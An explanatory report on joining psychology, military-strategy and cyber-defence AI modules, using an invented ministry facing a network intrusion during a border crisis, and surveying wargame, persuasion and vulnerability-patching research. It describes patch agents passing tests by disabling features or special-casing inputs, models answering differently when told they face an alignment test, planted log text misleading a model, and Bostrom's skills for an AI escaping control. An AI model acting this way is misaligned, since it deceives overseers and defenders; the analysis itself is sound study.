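# Combining specialised AI systems: psychology, military-strategy and cyber-defence modules working as one

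## What a composite AI system is and where the idea comes from

A composite AI system is two or more AI systems joined so that the output of one affects what another does. The parts often come from different makers and fields, and each works on its own. People join them because the whole can sometimes do a job that no part can do alone. One such combination joins a system that models human behaviour, one that plans military strategy and one that defends computer networks. Versions of all three already exist, but it is much less clear what they could do together.

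A module is an AI system built for one field that now serves as part of a larger system. A hand-off is the passing of a result from one module to the next, in a form the next can use. A composite capability is a task that the joined system can perform but no single module can. Two malware detectors that vote will probably catch more malware than one would, but each could already detect malware, so voting improves performance without adding a composite capability. Summarising a Korean document in English is a composite capability if one module only translates and the other only summarises English. The integrator is the organisation that joins the modules, often without having built any of them.

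### Models and systems

Newspapers use "model" and "system" interchangeably. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between the two terms ambiguous in many of them. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. On these definitions, an operator's standing instructions to a chatbot and a database the chatbot consults are both outside the model.

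The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction. Under Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own.

This matters for composites because a model can act only through the system around it. Sun and colleagues give the example of a game-playing AI, in which the model produces a probability for each possible move and the surrounding software makes the move. In network defence, a model can likewise output a 93 per cent probability that an intruder controls a server, but the server stays connected until a program with an account on the firewall cuts it off. A useful description of a composite therefore has to cover the models, the tools they can call, the data they can read, their permissions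 and the people who approve or refuse proposed actions.

Sun and colleagues would be uneasy about that last item. They trace part of the confusion over definitions to a 2019 framework from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which allowed human beings to serve as a system's sensors and actuators. Under that framework, a credit-scoring program becomes a hybrid of software and bank staff. Their caution makes sense for a law that must assign duties. But an account of what an assembly can do should include the duty officer who must approve a firewall change, because the same software can do different things under a different approval rule.

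Their paper also gives a test for telling a composite from one large model. Trained parts count as one model if they jointly produce a single inference that none of them can produce alone. A mixture-of-experts network, which sends each piece of input to a few of its many internal sub-networks, is therefore one model. A psychology module and a cyber-defence module still count as two models when combined if each can run alone.

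Many modules are now agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt over many steps and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. It lists delegating tasks to other agents as an example, so a single agent may already be the start of a composite system. The European Commission says an agent is typically a system that contains a general-purpose model. It says "typically" because the law does not define "agent".

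Sun and colleagues report that in September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chat app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because the app's own components had led the model to produce the material. A ministry that buys three modules and combines them would be in a similar position, because the suppliers provide most of the system's ability but the ministry decides how the parts affect one another.

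### An intrusion during a border crisis

Suppose a country is in a standoff with a neighbour, and both sides have moved troops closer to the border. Technicians at the country's defence ministry then find an intruder in the logistics network, the computers that schedule fuel, spare parts and trucks. They cannot yet tell whether the intruder is only reading or is ready to scramble the schedules. The ministry could throw the intruder out at once, watch quietly, accuse the neighbour in public, complain in private, or do several of these in some order. It has three modules to help it decide.

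| Module | What it provides | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | An estimate of how the other side's leaders would read each response | Which response serves the ministry best, and whether the technicians can carry it out tonight |
| Strategy | A ranking of the responses | How these particular leaders would react, and how much of the network will still work in the morning |
| Cyber defence | Containment of the intruder and repair of the damage | Whether fast, visible containment would make the crisis worse |

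Suppose, in an invented example, that the quickest plan to contain the intruder takes the fuel scheduler offline for nine hours and stops the convoys. The plan is excellent network defence, but to the neighbouring country, the sudden halt in routine traffic could look like an army clearing its roads before an attack. The psychology module can flag that risk only if it receives technical information about the servers, including how long the scheduler will be offline. The strategy module can then compare this plan with a slower one that isolates one depot at a time, and perhaps rank the slower plan first, together with a private message to the neighbour's general staff. That ranking holds only if the cyber-defence module finds that the intruder cannot do serious harm in the meantime.

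Together, the modules produce a repair schedule that takes account of how a foreign government will see it. None of them could have produced it alone. Officials still make the decision, and the duty officer still holds the permission to disconnect anything.

A ministry can get the same result as a composite system by putting an intelligence analyst, a planner and a network engineer in one room. Any composite has to do at least as well as that team, which is a fairly high standard.

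### Lem's toothpaste and Bostrom's superpowers

The idea that harmless-looking parts can be dangerous together is older than modern AI. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger retell an example that the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote in the 1960s. People ask an advisory machine to stop population growth, and it recommends a certain toothpaste and, separately, a certain treatment for baldness. Each activates a gene, and the two genes are dangerous only in combination, so testing each product separately would not reveal the danger. In Lem's telling, the machine has no ill will and simply finds a solution to the goal it was given.

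The list that put strategy, psychology and hacking side by side came half a century later. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked which skills would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world, and named six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, sets out the list with the use of each:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own abilities
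- strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning human support and escaping control
- hacking, for taking over hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating military force or surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning money

Three of Bostrom's six superpowers correspond loosely to the ministry's modules. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world, which is more than any ministry needs to repair a logistics network. His list also describes the offensive side of each field, whereas the ministry wants to predict people without manipulating them and to defend its machines without breaking into anyone else's.

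A more important difference is that Bostrom mostly had one system in mind, which starts with some skills and acquires the others. *Superintelligence 8* builds on this by treating the skills as convertible. Hacking or economic productivity could bring in funds, and plenty of funds plus ordinary human social skill might recruit the researchers needed to improve the AI. Conversion takes time, however, and the ministry has one night, so it cannot make up for a missing module by turning surplus skill at network repair into an understanding of the neighbour's cabinet.

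The same notes quote an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse. Davis was writing about superintelligence, but his doubt also applies to composite systems, because a list of a system's skills does not show what it can accomplish.

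### Turchin's argument for combining narrow AI

In his 2018 essay *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, considers what AI could achieve without superintelligence. He starts from the premise that nobody knows how to make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so somebody has to stop others from building one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had earlier proposed an "AI Nanny" to watch over the world, but it would itself be superintelligent and so would pose the same safety problem. Turchin therefore looks for a version made of narrow AI, meaning systems that excel in one domain but lack general intelligence. In his scenario, a nuclear power's intelligence service first gains a decisive strategic advantage, an edge large enough to take over the world, and then uses it to run a global surveillance system that blocks dangerous AI research.

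Turchin considers several types of narrow AI that could give such an edge, including systems that draw on huge stores of data, simulations of the world and its people, programs that win strategy games, code-breaking machines, and tools that help groups of people think together. He notes that a game-playing program such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go player, has the rules of its game as a complete model of its world. It could plan in the real world only if it had a hand-built model or a link to one of the simulations, and it might also need another system to turn a messy situation into a game with definite moves.

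Turchin's main conclusion is that a decisive advantage would probably require several of these types together, so the size of the project matters more than any single invention. By size he means money first, then talented people, then the coordination that makes separate projects work as one. He thought only the United States and China had the resources and determination for such a project.

The argument has serious weaknesses, some of which Turchin points out himself. It is entirely speculative, with no experimental support and no estimate of how large is large enough. His best historical case is the bombe, the electromechanical machine that helped the Allies read German Enigma traffic in the Second World War. But the bombe was one narrow machine, and its value depended on a big human organisation that intercepted, translated and used the messages. It is therefore much better evidence for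 the point about organisation than for the point about combining types of AI.

The world model is a bigger problem. Turchin concedes that a perfect one is unlikely without general AI and hard to build for a chaotic world. If the planner needs a model that only general AI can build, the route through narrow AI depends on general AI after all. He partly answers this by arguing that the model doesn't have to be perfect, because the side with the better one would win. That may hold on average over a long contest, but in a crisis decided by a single choice, the better model can still be wrong.

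A larger project has the resources for more modules, but the number of pairs grows faster than the number of modules. Three modules form three pairs and ten form forty-five, and somebody has to make the pairs that matter work together. Turchin counts coordination among the things a big project has, but it also tends to fail in big projects.

Turchin presents the plan as what a hypothetical "rational" agent might do and does not recommend it. He calls it potentially dangerous and immoral, since it could mean starting a war against the whole world without an overwhelming lead, and he expects any such lead to last a year at most. He also writes, however, that it might be the only chance. Turchin and Denkenberger likewise judge that an advantage from narrow AI would not be overwhelming and might require physical war. Turchin also assumed in the essay that narrow AI was advancing quickly while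 general AI lagged. This assumption has held up poorly, since one general-purpose model can now be the core of all three of the ministry's modules, with different data, tools and permissions around it.

Even without the world takeover, two of Turchin's points apply to the ministry. A planner depends on somebody else's picture of the world, and making the parts work together is a separate job. A 2022 report on integration from NSI, a US research firm, argues that military integration can decide battles. It cites how German forces between the world wars overtook the British and French in combined arms, the use of tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft as one force. Britain and France also had tanks and aircraft. The analogy is limited because an army can drill its units together for years under one command, while three modules from three suppliers may be used together for the first time on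 the night of the crisis.

### Compound AI systems

Engineers came to the same idea for more practical reasons. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) observed that more and more of the best AI results came from systems made of several parts. They define a compound AI system as one that tackles tasks with multiple interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, retrievers that fetch documents, or external tools. This term is broader than "composite", since a chatbot with a search engine is a compound system but has only one module.

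*AI System-to-Model Innovation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that joining components can enable entirely new tasks as well as improve a model's performance. It also uses self-driving cars to show how loose the boundary between a system and a single model is. A car can detect objects with a separate network for each sensor, combining their predictions afterwards, or with one network that takes in all the sensor data at once. The two designs are interchangeable for that task. Developers sometimes move from separate networks to a single one, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, which used one network both to choose moves and to judge positions.

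A capability that needs a composite system this year may later need only a single model. Eric Drexler has proposed that many bounded AI services could together do the work of a general AI. The newer "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general ability may first appear across a network of narrower agents. Both ideas depend on composite systems lasting for some time.

### Why these three fields complement one another

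Psychology modules predict people, strategy modules choose among actions, and cyber-defence modules act on machines. Decision theory shows how the pieces fit. A planner that wants the best response *a* from a set *A* of feasible responses looks for the one with the highest value of

Σ P(*r* | *a*) × U(*a*, *r*)

where the sum runs over the other side's possible reactions *r*, P(*r* | *a*) is the probability of that reaction to that response, and U(*a*, *r*) is how good the outcome would be for the ministry. The strategy module supplies U and does the comparing. It has no special knowledge of P, which is a matter of psychology, or of *A*, which depends on what the technicians can do to the network in the time available. Once officials have chosen, the cyber-defence module also carries out the technical part of the response.

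Some invented numbers show how much this can change. Each plan is scored by its expected harm, so lower is better, and escalation counts as 100 points. The fast plan leaves 1 point of damage to the network, and the slow plan leaves 4. A strategy module with no information about the neighbour's leaders might assign both plans a 2 per cent chance of escalation. The fast plan then scores 1 + 2 = 3 and the slow plan scores 4 + 2 = 6, so the fast plan ranks first. If the psychology module reports that the fast plan's nine-hour halt carries a 10 per cent chance of escalation, while the slow plan stays at 2 per cent, the fast plan scores 1 + 10 = 11 and the slow plan ranks first with 6. If the cyber-defence module then reports that the intruder can spread between depots faster than technicians can isolate them, the slow plan is removed from *A*, and the fast plan ranks first again despite its 10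 per cent risk of escalation.

The same arithmetic shows that an error in one module can make the composite's recommendation wrong. With the slow plan at 6 points, the two plans tie when the fast plan's risk of escalation is 5 per cent. If the true risk is 4 per cent and the psychology module reports 10, the ministry picks the wrong plan, however good the other two modules are. The recommendation therefore depends on whether software can distinguish a 4 per cent chance that a few foreign leaders will escalate from a 10 per cent chance.

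## What psychology, military-strategy and cyber-defence modules do separately

Researchers have measured all three kinds of module quite carefully, but mostly on tasks that only resemble the ones the ministry needs done. For example, the best evidence that software can predict people comes from small choices that volunteers make in psychology experiments, and these are much easier to predict than a foreign cabinet's decisions.

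### Predicting what people will choose

The best-known psychology module is Centaur, a language model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Centaur* as a general predictor of human choices and published the work in *Nature* the following year. The model takes a written transcript of an experiment, with the instructions and everything the participant has seen and chosen so far, and gives a probability for each choice the participant could make next. For example, if a volunteer has been choosing between two slot machines and the left one has just stopped paying, Centaur might give a 70 per cent probability that the volunteer will switch to the right one.

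Researchers made Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model whose weights anyone can download, on a dataset called Psych-101. They wrote no psychological theory into the model. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), the dataset consists of 160 experiments rewritten as ordinary text. Some test memory or learning from examples. Others are multi-armed bandits, in which people choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, or Markov decision processes, in which each choice changes the situation for the next one. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, gives the total as over 10 million trials from about 60,000 people.

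Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose choices they had kept out of the training data. They scored each model by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks scored 0.56, and the unmodified Llama scored 0.58. In probabilities, Centaur typically gave the actual choice about 64 per cent (e^−0.44) and the specialised models about 57 per cent. Centaur is a solid improvement on models that took psychologists decades to develop, but it still leaves plenty of doubt about what any one person will do next.

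A harder test used experiments that differed from anything in the training data. The researchers changed the cover story of one task from spaceships to magic carpets, gave another task three options instead of two, and added logical-reasoning questions, a type of problem absent from Psych-101. Centaur predicted people's responses better than the unmodified Llama did in all three cases.

Pirolli accepts that Centaur predicts well but argues that it is a step towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition, not towards a unified theory of cognition. Pirolli also notes that the 2024 preprint called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the researchers toned this down for publication. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* also criticises the inference that a model shares people's mental mechanisms because it matches their choices. A pocket calculator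 and a schoolchild both answer 144 to twelve times twelve, but studying the calculator reveals little about how the child thinks.

If the ministry only wants a forecast, it can leave the theory to psychologists as long as the new case resembles the old ones. When it doesn't, a theory of why people take risks at least gives some indication of when they will stop, whereas a fitted model can keep producing confident probabilities well outside the range of its data. A cabinet in a border crisis is well outside that range because its members decide as a group, with advisers, over days, and may be trying to mislead whoever is predicting them. They also haven't left the kind of input Centaur uses, a transcript of several hundred earlier choices in the same situation.

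A wargame from June 2026 comes closer to the ministry's problem. In George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard with a naval escort. ChatGPT's instructions required it to weigh strategic priorities, institutional influences and the risk of escalation each turn before choosing a single Russian response. This seems a sensible way to represent a government, but a game of this kind can't show how accurate the portrayal was, because there was no real Russian decision to compare with the output.

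### Persuasion is a different skill

Predicting people and influencing them both use the probability of a reaction given an action, the P(*r* | *a*) of the ministry's decision. A predictor estimates this probability for each reaction. A system that tries to influence someone starts from the reaction it wants and looks for the action, usually a message, that makes that reaction most likely. Anyone with a good enough predictor could in principle test messages on it until one worked, but the largest trials of AI persuasion suggest that modelling the individual makes little difference in practice.

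Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported these trials in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which *Science* later published. Their three experiments covered 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants talked with a model by text and then rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would move them 15.9 points.

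Tailoring the argument to the person added little. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and telling it how to persuade made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most successful approach was to fill the conversation with information. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, and those that produced more factual claims on average also tended to persuade participants more.

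Many of the extra claims were wrong. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that methods for making models more persuasive also made them less accurate. About 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive configurations, compared with 16 per cent on average.

These participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, and the experiments recorded their ratings on a screen rather than votes or orders to troops. Still, the experiments are much larger than any human-subject research in the other two fields, and they have a practical lesson for the ministry's private message to the neighbour's general staff. A module tuned for persuasion would probably write a longer message with more claims, more of them false, and the general staff would have people to check them. The ministry needs a module that predicts how the general staff would receive an accurate message,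 and it should keep that module separate from anything trained to win arguments.

### Language models in simulated crises

The strategy modules in most published research are general-purpose language models. The model receives a description of a crisis and, usually, a list of possible moves, then writes out some reasoning and picks a move. In an early study, summarised in a policy brief by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), five off-the-shelf models ran simulated countries. All five showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict, and this led to nuclear use in some cases. The most escalatory model was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage that uses people's ratings to steer a model's answers.

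In the most detailed study since then, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, so neither could simply react. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. To represent accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side that had the accident knew.

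About 95 per cent of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and strikes were also poor deterrents, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them.

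Payne's games measured prediction too, because the models had to forecast each other. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts missed by 85 points on average in games without a deadline, which is fairly accurate on a scale of that length, while Gemini 3 Flash missed by 149. Under a deadline, however, good predictors failed badly. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and won six of its eight deadline games, because it escalated far more when time was running out. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. The ministry's psychology module would face the same difficulty if the neighbour's leaders had behaved cautiously for years and now believed they had two days left. (Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios,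 so some of the change could come from other features of those scenarios.)

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes more from a game's objectives than from the models, so the 95 per cent figure may not be a property of language models. They ran a wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory. AI players avoided war in the original game, and again after the designers gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson don't claim to have settled the question, because they had only a few runs of each version and their players could write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu.

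If they are right, an official's wording of the goal is one of the most important inputs to a strategy module. The same software could easily produce different rankings for "get the intruder out of the logistics network" and "get the intruder out without alarming the neighbour". An official working at two in the morning may not notice that they have chosen one goal over the other.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used simpler questions in a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models had five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of these answers, depending on the model,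 and nuclear use itself in under 2 per cent.

Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, while Jensen and colleagues found nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers. The two figures count different things. Payne's games had many turns in which a player could cross the nuclear threshold, and a losing player faced defeat, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for only one recommendation. But a reader who knew only one of these studies would have a very misleading idea of what such models do.

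The instability of the answers is more worrying for a ministry than their average. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, though only the order of the options had changed. On average, the models recommended nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues are careful not to call it bias.

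Other researchers have changed models' answers by altering a single feature of the prompt. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 fairly recent models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war. Each of 32 scenarios combined high or low values of five factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. In half of the 12,800 trials, an extra sentence told the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. The number of civilian victims also became the most influential factor for 12 models, whereas the chance of success had been the most influential for 17 without the sentence. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether changing the language could make models more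 restrained. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, it found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that American students had used in four crisis exercises. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, after events had moved on, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. The students were not cabinet ministers and their choices were not necessarily right, so low agreement does not mean the models chose badly. But a crisis lasts for more than one round, and a planner who has checked only the software's first recommendation against human judgement knows little about how closely the second will match it.

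### How much a simulated crisis can show

Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, with fictional states and victory conditions borrowed from game theory, and no real lives are at stake. The models may be drawing on Cold War writing about nuclear strategy more than on the situation in front of them. League and Dawson saw something like this in a set of Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the world. There has also been no nuclear war between great powers, so nobody's escalation rates can be checked against a real case. Running a model a thousand times doesn't solve this, because it only gives a precise measurement of that model, including any bias it has.

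League and Dawson point out that some of these complaints apply equally to wargames with human players. Human players vary in background and mood, they are costly to assemble, and games encourage them to act when real leaders might wait. Simulation also suits a language model better than a person in one respect. A general knows that the missiles in an exercise are imaginary and feels differently about them, whereas a language model would receive a written description in both an exercise and a real crisis, so the difference between them is smaller for the model. Chupilkin's result limits this argument, since one sentence about testing was enough to change the answers, and a real crisis would differ from an exercise by more than one sentence.

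The simulations are therefore reasonable evidence of how a given model responds to a given kind of text, but weak evidence of how a real crisis would go. The ministry should use them to reject any strategy module whose recommendation flips between runs, though passing this test would not show that a module's advice was good.

### Drafting courses of action

Military planners also use AI to draft courses of action, which are plans that say which units do what, in what order and with what support. The US Air Force has tested software for this in a series of experiments called DASH. According to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies' tools in the second experiment each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and were about as accurate as people.

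In the third experiment, in 2025, AI tools generated courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

This comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the problems deliberately took the human participants outside their normal training and put them under time pressure (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The people and the software received the same briefing of about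 20 pages, but the company behind the winning tool first cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the narrative parts into a format its software could process. Ohlund also said that none of the industry tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) explain "viable" as whether a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. This test doesn't measure how good the outcome would be or predict what the other side would do next. Nearly every plan on the ministry's list, including the one that starts a war, could pass such a test.

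The tools are still useful, because they let a planner start from thirty workable drafts instead of a blank page. One participant in the third DASH experiment described some of the output as about 80 per cent of a solution. But the impressive numbers in military planning come from questions with a checkable answer, such as whether the aircraft has enough fuel to get there. The only evidence on how well the tools judge which workable plan is wisest comes from the simulated crises.

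### Finding and repairing flaws in software

Cyber defence has much better measurements. A typical repair module is an agent, which *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes as a language model inside a program that gives it a command line, a file editor and sometimes a web browser. The agent receives a description of a bug. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model signals that it has finished or runs out of steps. The output is a patch, a change to the code that should remove the flaw. Agents that look for flaws work in much the same way, but they start from a body of code and produce reports.

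In the broadest survey of results, *SoK* (November 2026), Lbath, Suri and colleagues collected more than 50,000 sources and rated AI systems on four tasks: finding a flaw, confirming that it is real, patching it, and checking the patch. They measured correctness as precision, the share of delivered results that hold up when a maintainer or independent reviewer checks them, and autonomy by how much of the work a human still does. By October 2025, agents had done all four tasks on real software with no human intervention.

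AI systems have quickly become more precise at finding software flaws. In mid-2025, companies judged 72 per cent of 886 reports they had received from an agent called XBOW to be genuine. In 2026, independent firms confirmed 90.6 per cent of 1,752 findings by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then open only to selected partners. Restricting such models has not kept the ability scarce for long. By October 2026, a publicly available program running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, was producing reports that proved true 94.5 per cent of the time. Careless use gives much worse results, and maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, could confirm only about 5 per cent of the reports they received in 2025.

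A module with high precision raises few false alarms, but it may still miss most of the flaws. A module that reported one flaw a year and was always right would have a precision of 100 per cent. Lbath and colleagues chose precision because somebody can check every report, while nobody knows how many flaws in real software the agents have missed.

Patches are harder to judge than reports. The usual automatic test feeds the patched program an input that used to trigger the flaw. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* explains that an agent can pass this test by disabling the feature that contained the flaw, or by writing a special case for that one input. It may also find the real fix in the project's history or on the internet, which makes it look more capable than it is. A patch that passes the test but leaves the flaw in place is worse than no patch, because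 the owner stops looking for the flaw.

The best published figure for patches comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for partners, where owners later reversed only 0.53 per cent of the fixes. This somewhat understates the error rate, since a bad fix isn't reversed until somebody notices it. Lbath and colleagues found that evidence on checking patches comes mostly from the companies that build the systems. On one benchmark of real fixes, a language model acting as judge agreed with a careful human reading 85 per cent of the time, which is useful but well short of a guarantee.

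Faster modules have not yet produced faster repairs overall. The number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but in the main series of coordinated disclosures that Lbath and colleagues examined, the median time from report to fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Of 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly to outside maintainers, only 5 per cent had led to a fix by November. Vendors that scanned their own code did much better, and three of them shipped many times more fixes than before. The ministry is in a similar position to those vendors when it controls its own logistics software, but when a supplier controls the software, the ministry must rely on the supplier to fix it.

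### Catching an intruder

On the night of the crisis, the ministry's problem is somebody who is already inside its network. The cyber-defence module takes in network logs and alerts, and outputs a judgement about which alerts are real attacks and what to do about them. The evidence for this use is far thinner. Lbath and colleagues grade it as weak, although they have 17 statements recommending AI for the task.

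One vendor reports 80 per cent precision over 120 days of live use, so one alarm in five was false. In another study, a system for sorting alerts missed at least 40.4 per cent of the alerts caused by attacks in one scenario. These figures come from different systems, but together they give a rough idea of how a module with both faults would perform. Out of 100 alerts caused by real attacks, it would catch about 60 and miss about 40. It would also raise about 15 false alarms, because the 60 correct alarms would be 80 per cent of a total of 75. Technicians could manage 15 false alarms, but the 40 missed alerts could include the one caused by the intruder in the fuel scheduler.

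Intruders can also write to the logs the module reads. Lbath and colleagues mention an experiment in which text planted in the logs misled a model. A language model may treat such text as information or even as an instruction.

Containment is even harder to assess. The ministry's choice between taking the scheduler offline for nine hours and isolating one depot at a time is a question of network configuration. Lbath and colleagues left network configuration out of their ratings because there is no comparable way to check whether it is correct. A module with an excellent record on software flaws may therefore have no record on the decision that worries the neighbour.

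### How soon anyone can tell that a module was wrong

The differences in evidence between the three fields come largely from how quickly and how cheaply somebody can check an answer.

| Output | What checks it | How soon | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software patch | An automatic test, then the maintainer | Minutes for the test, sometimes months for the maintainer | A flaw that the test no longer triggers |
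| An alarm about an intruder | An analyst's investigation | Hours or days | Intrusions that raised no alarm |
| A forecast of a volunteer's choice | The choice itself | Seconds | How the same person acts outside the laboratory |
| A forecast of a foreign cabinet's reaction | The reaction to the response the ministry took | Days to years | Reactions to every other response |
| A ranking of responses | No direct check | Almost never | Whether a different choice would have turned out better |

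Fast checks help developers as well as buyers, because developers can use them to train models. Centaur exists because 10 million human choices were available to compare with predictions. Repair agents improve by attempting fixes and learning from the ones that pass. However, models trained this way also learn the check's weaknesses. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* warns that every false pass in the training data teaches a model to produce more patches that only look right.

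Strategy problems have no comparable set of right answers. Jensen and colleagues marked no answer in their benchmark as correct, partly because even experts disagree sharply about such cases. A developer can get quick feedback by training a planner on games, which have winners. But then the planner learns to win by the rules of the game, and League and Dawson's experience with Red suggests that the results can depend heavily on what those rules reward.

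Forecasts about leaders can be checked in principle, but the check needs many cases. In the ministry's problem, the module estimates a 10 per cent risk of escalation, while the true figure might be 4 per cent. In 20 similar crises, a 10 per cent risk would produce two escalations on average and a 4 per cent risk would produce about one, but either could easily produce exactly one. Telling the two rates apart with ordinary statistical confidence (a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference) takes roughly 100 crises. The crises would all have to be of the same kind, and the ministry would have to respond to each in the same way.

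League and Dawson propose substitutes for this missing record. Researchers could compare a model's choices with the best strategy in games simple enough to solve mathematically, test it on historical crises with altered facts to see whether it is merely reproducing memorised history, or compare it with human players in the same game. They accept that none of these methods fully solves the problem.

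## How separate modules are joined

An officer at the ministry could join the three modules by hand, copying each answer into the next program. This works, but it is slow, and the officer has to decide each time what to copy. Software can do the copying and make some of those decisions. Chains, routers, orchestrators, shared workspaces and voting all do this by passing messages between modules, without changing the modules themselves. Model merging instead combines the modules' weights into a single model.

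### Chains and routers

A chain runs the modules in an order the designer chooses in advance, and each module's output becomes the next one's input. At the ministry, the cyber-defence module would list ways to contain the intruder, the psychology module would add a forecast to each, and the strategy module would rank them. Nobody has to choose which module runs next, which makes a chain easy to test and to explain to a minister.

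Information in a chain only moves forward. If the ranking depends on whether the intruder can spread between depots, the strategy module cannot request that information. A wrong answer near the start passes to every later module, and none of them is designed to check it. If a module returns no output, the chain stops unless the designer has set a default value. A default can be worse than stopping, because the later modules can't distinguish it from a real forecast.

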